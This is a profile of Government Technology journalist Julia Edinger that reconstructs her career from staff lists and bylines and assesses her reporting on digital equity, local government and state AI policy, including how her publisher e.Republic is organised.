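# Julia Edinger: Career and Reporting at Government Technology

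## Education, employer and posts since 2021

Julia Edinger is a journalist at Government Technology, a US magazine and news site about technology in state and local government. Her articles date back to at least May 2021 and cover local government, digital equity (the aim that everyone has the internet access, devices and skills needed to take part in society) and AI policy (the laws, executive orders and internal rules by which states and localities govern AI). The magazine first listed her as a staff writer, and she was a senior staff writer by September 2025. Little else about her career is public. Her official biography is three sentences long, so most of the chronology comes from staff lists and dated articles.

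### Government Technology and its publisher

Government Technology is a trade publication from e.Republic, a company in Folsom, California. e.Republic describes the main readers as elected officials, chief information officers and other public-sector technology leaders, and also lists procurement executives, project managers and network administrators. Government Technology's *About Us* page adds managers and technology staff "at all levels of government". The publication's reporters write for people who may have to buy or run the kind of system they are reading about.

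e.Republic claims more than 4.5 million unique visitors a year, over 70,000 monthly subscribers and over 93,000 newsletter subscribers. These are the publisher's own figures, and they appear on a page that also offers a media kit, the packet of facts a publication gives to advertisers. The print magazine has become less frequent during Edinger's time there. In early 2023 it came out monthly except in February, May, August and November. By 2025 it had seasonal issues, and the fall one, whose cover appears in Government Technology's *2026 Editorial Calendar*, was only the fourth of the year.

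Most of e.Republic's other businesses serve either government officials or the companies that want to sell to them. The companies can buy market-intelligence tools, one of which offers inside access to the people, deals and legislation behind technology spending in particular states. *GovTech Market Insights* (2021), an e.Republic newsletter for these companies, promoted a 12-part certification course on selling to state and local government. The company also runs conferences, and a 2021 advertisement invited readers to attend or sponsor "digital government summits" in 40 states, cities and regions, all virtual that year.

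On the government side, e.Republic runs research and advisory institutes. The Government Technology site's menu links to the Center for Digital Government, the Center for Digital Education and the Center for Public Sector AI. The AI center's stated purpose is to help public agencies "unlock the potential of AI", so the publisher has an interest in the adoption of a technology that its reporters also cover. The company also gives awards, including one for technology projects in special districts (local bodies such as water authorities and library systems), and publishes rankings. The best known ranking is probably the GovTech 100, a yearly list of companies with government customers. When the magazine introduced the 2021 list, its editor, Noelle Knell, put the companies' combined funding at $3.2 billion.

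e.Republic owns other publications too. According to GFOA, the association of government finance officers, it bought Governing, a magazine that Congressional Quarterly had launched in 1987, in 2009. Knell is now executive editor across the group, and her profile, Government Technology's *Noelle Knell*, has Governing, Emergency Management and Industry Insider among the titles she directs.

Companies can also pay for articles. One in the July/August 2021 issue describes how Oakland County, Michigan, replaced its old call-center phones with Amazon Connect, a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS). It is headed "Government Technology case study", with the word "advertisement" alongside. Several parts of the magazine's publisher worked on a cloud-security article in the October/November 2021 issue. The Center for Digital Government surveyed technology officials with AWS, and 46 percent of them said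 a shortage of technical staff was holding back their move to the cloud. The magazine's Content Studio then wrote up the results with input from AWS, as a note at the end of the article disclosed. The article recommended cloud services, which AWS sells. Labels on the website are shorter. One page of its article listing from September 2021 has three items under the heading "Sponsored" among the ordinary news.

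The magazine's staff lists place Edinger on the news side, under "Editorial", and the head of the Content Studio under "Publishing" with the sales staff. The two sides have shared a manager at a higher level. In November 2024, e.Republic (2024) announced that Heidi Lorenzen, a former marketing executive at the government-software company Accela, would oversee editorial, marketing and design as chief content officer. This describes how the employer is organized and is not evidence about any particular article by Edinger.

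### Education and earlier work

Edinger has a bachelor's degree in English from the University of Toledo, in Ohio, and "has since worked in publishing and media", according to Government Technology's official biography of her on its sister site, Industry Insider.

Only that one sentence concerns her past, and it does not give her graduation year, an earlier employer or the date she joined Government Technology. "Publishing and media" could mean a newspaper, a book publisher or a marketing department. It could also mean Government Technology itself, in which case it would not refer to an earlier job. The word "since" shows only that the work came after the degree. It is therefore unclear whether Edinger had been a reporter before 2021.

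The company publishes fuller profiles of some staff. Knell's lists the year she joined (2011), her earlier work in state and local government, her university and both of her majors. There seems to be no comparable profile of Edinger, and no other professional profile identifies her clearly enough to fill in the missing jobs.

### When she joined

The best evidence for her posts is the magazine's masthead, which lists staff and their titles in each issue. Unlike a web biography, each masthead comes from a dated issue and sorts the writers by rank.

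Judging by the mastheads of Government Technology alone, Edinger joined the magazine's staff between mid-December 2020 and early June 2021. The January/February 2021 masthead, whose production file is stamped 14 December 2020, does not list her. The July/August 2021 masthead, stamped 8 June 2021, lists her as a staff writer.

Government Technology's website lists articles by Edinger dated 20 May and 25 May 2021, and earlier ones may exist. A byline is weaker proof of employment than a masthead, since freelancers have bylines too. But the July/August masthead lists outside contributors separately, and Edinger is not among them. The simplest reading is that she was already on the staff when the May articles came out, which means she joined between mid-December 2020 and 20 May 2021. The mastheads of the three issues published between the January/February and July/August numbers could narrow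 the range further.

Edinger joined during a large turnover of staff writers. The January/February issue listed four: Skip Descant, Jed Pressgrove, Lucas Ropek and Andrew Westrope. By the summer, Pressgrove and Westrope had become editors, Ropek was no longer listed, and only Descant was still a staff writer. The four new staff writers were Edinger, Katya Maruri, Jule Pattison-Gordon and Brandon Paykamian.

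Government Technology still listed Edinger as a staff writer in its October/November 2021, January/February 2022 and January/February 2023 issues. In an online copy of the 2023 issue, *GT Magazine Demo* (2023), she is one of seven staff writers listed below Descant, the only senior staff writer.

### Promotion to senior staff writer

A copy of e.Republic's page about the magazine, archived in September 2025, lists Edinger as one of three senior staff writers, with Descant and Rueter. She is the only one of the four writers new in the summer of 2021 who is still listed. She was therefore promoted between the January/February 2023 issue and September 2025. The promotion may have come up to a few weeks before that issue's cover date, because the magazine finishes its masthead pages ahead of publication. If the issue followed the same schedule as the one two years earlier, its list was correct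 as of about mid-December 2022.

Copies of the site's *About Us* page give Edinger different titles. One stored on 26 December 2025 lists her among the senior staff writers. An undated copy lists her as a staff writer and only Descant and Rueter as senior staff writers.

The undated copy is probably older than the September 2025 page, because it lists Nikki Davidson as a staff writer and the September 2025 page lists her as a data reporter. It must be later than January 2023, because it includes several writers who were not on the masthead then and lists Dustin Haisler, chief innovation officer in that issue, as the company's president. If Davidson's title changed after the undated copy, Edinger's most likely did too. That would mean that Edinger remained a staff writer for some time after January 2023, and that Rueter, who joined the list after her, reached the senior rank first. Because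 the copy is undated, it does not narrow the range of possible dates for Edinger's change of title.

The biography on Industry Insider conflicts with all this. Copies saved in October and December 2025 still call her a "staff writer", when her own publisher was listing her as a senior one. Probably nobody had updated the biography; the saved copies show only that the text was online on those dates, and it could have been written years earlier. Whoever wrote it may also have used "staff writer" loosely, for any writer on the staff. Either way, the staff lists are the better guide to her rank, since they put senior staff writers and staff writers under separate headings.

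The same lists help distinguish her from people with similar names. Julia Gilban-Cohen, another e.Republic journalist, is listed separately on the September 2025 page as a staff writer. David Edinger, who also appears in government technology news, is a former chief information officer of Colorado and not a member of the magazine's staff.

Edinger's last recorded title is senior staff writer. The latest source for it is the *About Us* copy of 26 December 2025, and no 2026 masthead has been found to show whether she still holds it.

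## Reporting on local government, digital equity and AI, 2021 to 2026

Edinger's earliest known byline is on the 15 April 2021 edition of "What's New in Civic Tech", a weekly news roundup on technology projects that serve the public. She wrote it with Zack Quaintance, an associate editor at Government Technology. The headline concerned the departing head of the US Digital Service, a federal technology team. The edition appears in *Articles related to Digital Inclusion*, a reading list from the University of Southern California. It predates the first of the May articles on the magazine's own site by five weeks, so if Edinger was already on the staff, she had joined by mid-April.

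She probably started on the column within the month before that. In mid-March, *What's New in Civic Tech* on GovTech, the magazine's website, credited only the associate editor. USC's *Articles related to Digital Inclusion* lists her as the only author of the 3 June column, which had a headline about a global food data project.

Edinger seems to have taken up digital equity, her first regular subject, because the column already covered it regularly when she arrived. The mid-March edition opened with a $94 billion bill in Congress to build broadband networks and make internet service affordable, followed by a webinar series from the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a nonprofit.

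### "What's New in Digital Equity"

By late March 2022, GovTech had renamed its civic tech column *What's New in Digital Equity*. According to a note at the top, people in the field had increasingly turned to equity during the five years the column had covered civic tech. The column would still cover civic tech, but digital equity and digital inclusion (the practical work of getting people online) would now come first.

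Each edition was a set of short items that ended with the writer's name in parentheses, so Edinger's work is easy to separate from Quaintance's. In five editions from March 2022 to autumn 2023, she signed 16 of the 35 items. Most of hers are a few short paragraphs based on an official announcement, a tweet or a job listing. Quaintance wrote the opening item in four of the five editions, and these tend to be longer. One of them, in *What's New in Digital Equity*, covered a call by Rhode Island lawmakers for a broadband council and included advocates' concern that federal money was going to the biggest internet providers. None of Edinger's 16 items includes such an objection.

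Edinger wrote most often about public money. In the Rhode Island edition, she reported that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that oversees much of federal broadband spending, had hired Angela Thi Bennett as its first digital equity director. Bennett would direct $2.75 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law, and hers was the first federal job with "digital equity" in its title. Edinger also covered $232 million in Ohio grants for 33 broadband projects across 31 counties, and nearly $900,000 that Pennsylvania was giving to 21 organizations for computer skills training.

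Other items were clearly meant for people who work in the field. She shared New York's opening for a state director of digital equity, including the experience required, and in another edition that spring she shared openings for a broadband grants manager in Missouri and a volunteer in Philadelphia. Her item on Beaver County, Pennsylvania, is more substantial. The county had studied its broadband gaps in 2021 and was now putting nearly $20 million of federal pandemic aid into a program for parts of 28 municipalities, with completion due in December 2024. She described what the county planned and who was in charge, though it was too early to say whether the plan would work.

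### The Boston edition

Of the five editions of *What's New in Digital Equity*, only the one from 13 October 2022, which GovTech lists under both writers' names, opens with an item by Edinger. She reported that Boston Mayor Michelle Wu had announced an assessment of the city's needs, prepared by the firm CTC Technology and Energy. It had already guided some short-term projects and would be the foundation for a digital equity plan. According to the headline, Boston had shared the results of a digital equity survey, but the survey had not happened yet. The city still had to choose a partner to develop it and expected to carry it out over the following year.

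The City of Boston's announcement supports her version, since the city wrote that it "intends to select a partner" for the survey. The error was therefore in the headline, not the article. However, her item explains what the assessment was for without giving any of its findings.

The announcement also had figures that she left out. Santiago Garces, the city's chief information officer, said that about 32,000 households had no broadband at the start of the pandemic and that 30,000 households had since enrolled in new federal broadband benefits. A longer article could have explained that households with internet service could also claim the benefits, so the 30,000 were not necessarily among the 32,000 and Boston had not necessarily come close to closing the gap.

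Edinger wrote two more items that week. One was about Albuquerque's first Internet Resources Fair, where residents could learn about free public Wi-Fi and the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal discount on internet bills. Forty people came, and local providers signed up nine of them for the discount, one of the few measurable outcomes reported in her column items.

The other item reported that NTIA had picked the software company Salesforce to help manage and distribute $48 billion in broadband grants. It said Salesforce would "leverage its solutions to support and streamline this process", which is close to a vendor's language. It covered how applicants would use the new portal, but not the price of the contract or whether other companies had competed for it.

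### Her last known columns

About two weeks later, Quaintance opened an edition of *What's New in Digital Equity* with a think tank's report on the weakness of federal digital services. Edinger had three items in that edition. One was about Maryland's approval of a contract of up to $30 million for laptops for about 150,000 households. Another was about North Carolina giving public agencies and colleges more time to apply for $10 million in digital equity grants. The third was about a State Department mentoring program for women in technology, a subject outside the magazine's usual coverage.

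Around the turn of the year, Edinger wrote about a map from the Purdue Center for Regional Development that showed which parts of Indiana most needed help with digital equity. She quoted a tweet by the center's director, Roberto Gallardo.

Her item on California in *What's New in Digital Equity* is more critical of government. Edinger reported on the state's goal of getting 90 percent of low-income households online by 2024, and quoted Sunne Wright McPeak, head of the California Emerging Technology Fund, on the need to overcome "bureaucratic inertia". The fund works alongside government, and it later reposted part of the column on its own site.

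In a 2023 edition of the digital equity column, Edinger described a new database of state executive orders on digital transformation. It showed that 84 percent of states or territories had issued at least one since 2013, most often on cybersecurity. The database was to cover legislation and administrative rules later. States also use executive orders, legislation and administrative rules to govern AI, so she was writing about how states make technology policy while still on the column.

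The latest edition of GovTech's *What's New in Digital Equity* that is certain to include her work dates from autumn 2023. In it, she reported that Kansas had opened its digital equity plan for public comment, as part of a nationwide planning effort under the infrastructure law. She also reported that the National Institutes of Health would fund community organizations to study what shapes local health. One of the projects was looking at whether telehealth could improve preventive care in rural areas. It is not clear when she stopped contributing.

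### Reporting on cities and counties

Edinger also wrote full-length articles about local government. *Julia Edinger*, a page from the Benton Institute, a nonprofit that follows broadband policy, summarizes an undated article called "How COVID-19 Drove Digital Equity Work in Southern California". The article describes how Los Angeles officials used programs and partnerships to get devices, internet service and training to residents. Her source was Jeramy Gray, chief deputy in the county office that runs elections and keeps public records. Gray argued that handing out devices is not enough, because people also need to know how to use them. Unlike her column items, which mostly report that a program exists, this article discusses the problem the programs have to solve.

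*CITO Elizabeth Crowe Gets Cleveland 'Braced for the Future'* (Edinger, 2026), her most recent known article, is also about a city. Published on 3 June 2026, it profiles Cleveland's chief innovation and technology officer. According to its summary, Crowe is focused on continually changing the city's processes to keep up with rapid advances in technology, and she told Edinger that residents want to interact with government "differently". Those advances may well include AI, but neither the headline nor the summary mentions it. GovTech filed the profile under "Workforce & People" rather than in its AI section.

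### New Jersey's AI task force

The clearest example of Edinger's reporting on AI policy is an article about New Jersey's AI task force and its report. It probably dates from between October 2023, when Governor Phil Murphy set up the task force, and January 2026, when he left office, because it treats him as the current governor. Her title in the author line, senior staff writer, doesn't help date the article because GovTech puts newer titles on old articles, and the 2022 Boston column has the same one.

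At the end of the article, Edinger reports that the task force, an advisory body, had officially concluded its work. Beth Noveck, the state's chief AI strategist, expected little to change in practice because the members were state leaders who already dealt with each other regularly and often discussed AI. The governor could also create a similar group if one were needed. Noveck credited the governor with supporting responsible use of AI by forming the task force and paying for staff to learn new skills. Christopher Rein, the state's chief technology officer, said the most rewarding part of the work was the relationships, including those with schools and private companies.

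Both are state officials talking about their own state's project, and nobody in this closing passage disagrees with them. The shift from a formal body to informal conversation raises the question of what the public loses. Outsiders can read a task force's membership list and report, but for the conversations that followed, they have only Noveck's assurance that they were "continuing".

Like the column items, the passage relies on officials for its account of a government program, but here the officials speak at some length, and Edinger asks what happened after the project was announced. Her first article mainly about AI has not been identified, and she may have written this one well after she began covering the subject.

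### Her turn or the magazine's

It is unclear whether AI became one of Edinger's main subjects. Her official GovTech biography, *Julia Edinger*, lists no beat, and there is only one confirmed article on AI. Her known articles are consistent with a move toward AI policy after 2023, but also with general reporting that covered AI when it was in the news. Searching for more of her AI articles would not settle the question, because it would miss everything else she wrote as a full-time staff writer. In June 2026 she was still writing profiles of city officials.

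The whole magazine was probably moving in the same direction. A page of GovTech's article listing from October 2022 has about 25 entries. Two are about AI, one on new Google cloud products and the other on a professor's "genius grant", and neither is about government rules. By the summer of 2023, the magazine was covering such rules. GovTech's *Kansas Gov. Laura Kelly Implements Statewide AI Policy* described a state policy on how to use generative AI while protecting state information, and compared it with what other governments had done. Boston and Seattle had issued interim guidance so that staff could experiment safely. San Jose had warned employees that their searches were subject to the state's public records law, and Maine had temporarily banned the tools. It is not known whether Edinger wrote this article.

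The 2026 editorial calendar also gave AI a prominent place. Government Technology planned a winter feature called "Scaling AI: Moving Past the Pilot Phase" and built the summer issue around its AI 50 Awards. But only two of the year's eight themes have AI in the title. The others include data governance, modernization and the organization of government IT departments. The calendar is also a sales document, with deadlines for materials and an invitation to companies to "align your solutions" with what governments need, and its themes were subject to change. It is decent evidence of what the magazine thought would interest readers and advertisers, though only weak evidence of any one reporter's work.

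AI was also becoming part of the digital equity beat. GovTech's *Angela Siefer*, a collection of articles related to the head of the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, includes one from the alliance's 2024 conference in which experts discussed how the rapid spread of AI could create new inequities. The collection does not name the articles' authors, but a reporter who had covered digital equity for more than two years could have begun writing about AI as part of that beat.

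The second explanation looks somewhat stronger, partly because Edinger's regular subject had also changed in 2022, when the magazine decided that civic tech was now mostly about equity and renamed the column. A proper test would calculate AI's share of all the articles on her author page for each year and compare it with the shares for colleagues such as Skip Descant. AI had become her specialty if her share rose much faster than theirs, but if all the shares rose together, she was covering the same thing as everyone else at the magazine.

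### Her own views

None of these articles is a commentary, and none contains an opinion about AI that is clearly Edinger's. The favorable judgments in the New Jersey article are Noveck's and Rein's. Edinger's wording supports them slightly at most. She writes that Noveck "highlighted the importance" of the governor's backing, which assumes the backing was important. Such wording is common in news writing and is little evidence of what she thinks of AI.

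She is less guarded about digital equity. In the Maryland item, she writes that internet-enabled devices are "critical to ensuring adoption" of broadband, without attributing the claim to the state. In the item on health research, she likewise cites earlier findings that better internet access improves health outcomes, and does not question them. She seems to accept the basic case for getting people online, which was a premise of the column from the start. It is not known whether she is hopeful or worried about governments' use of AI.
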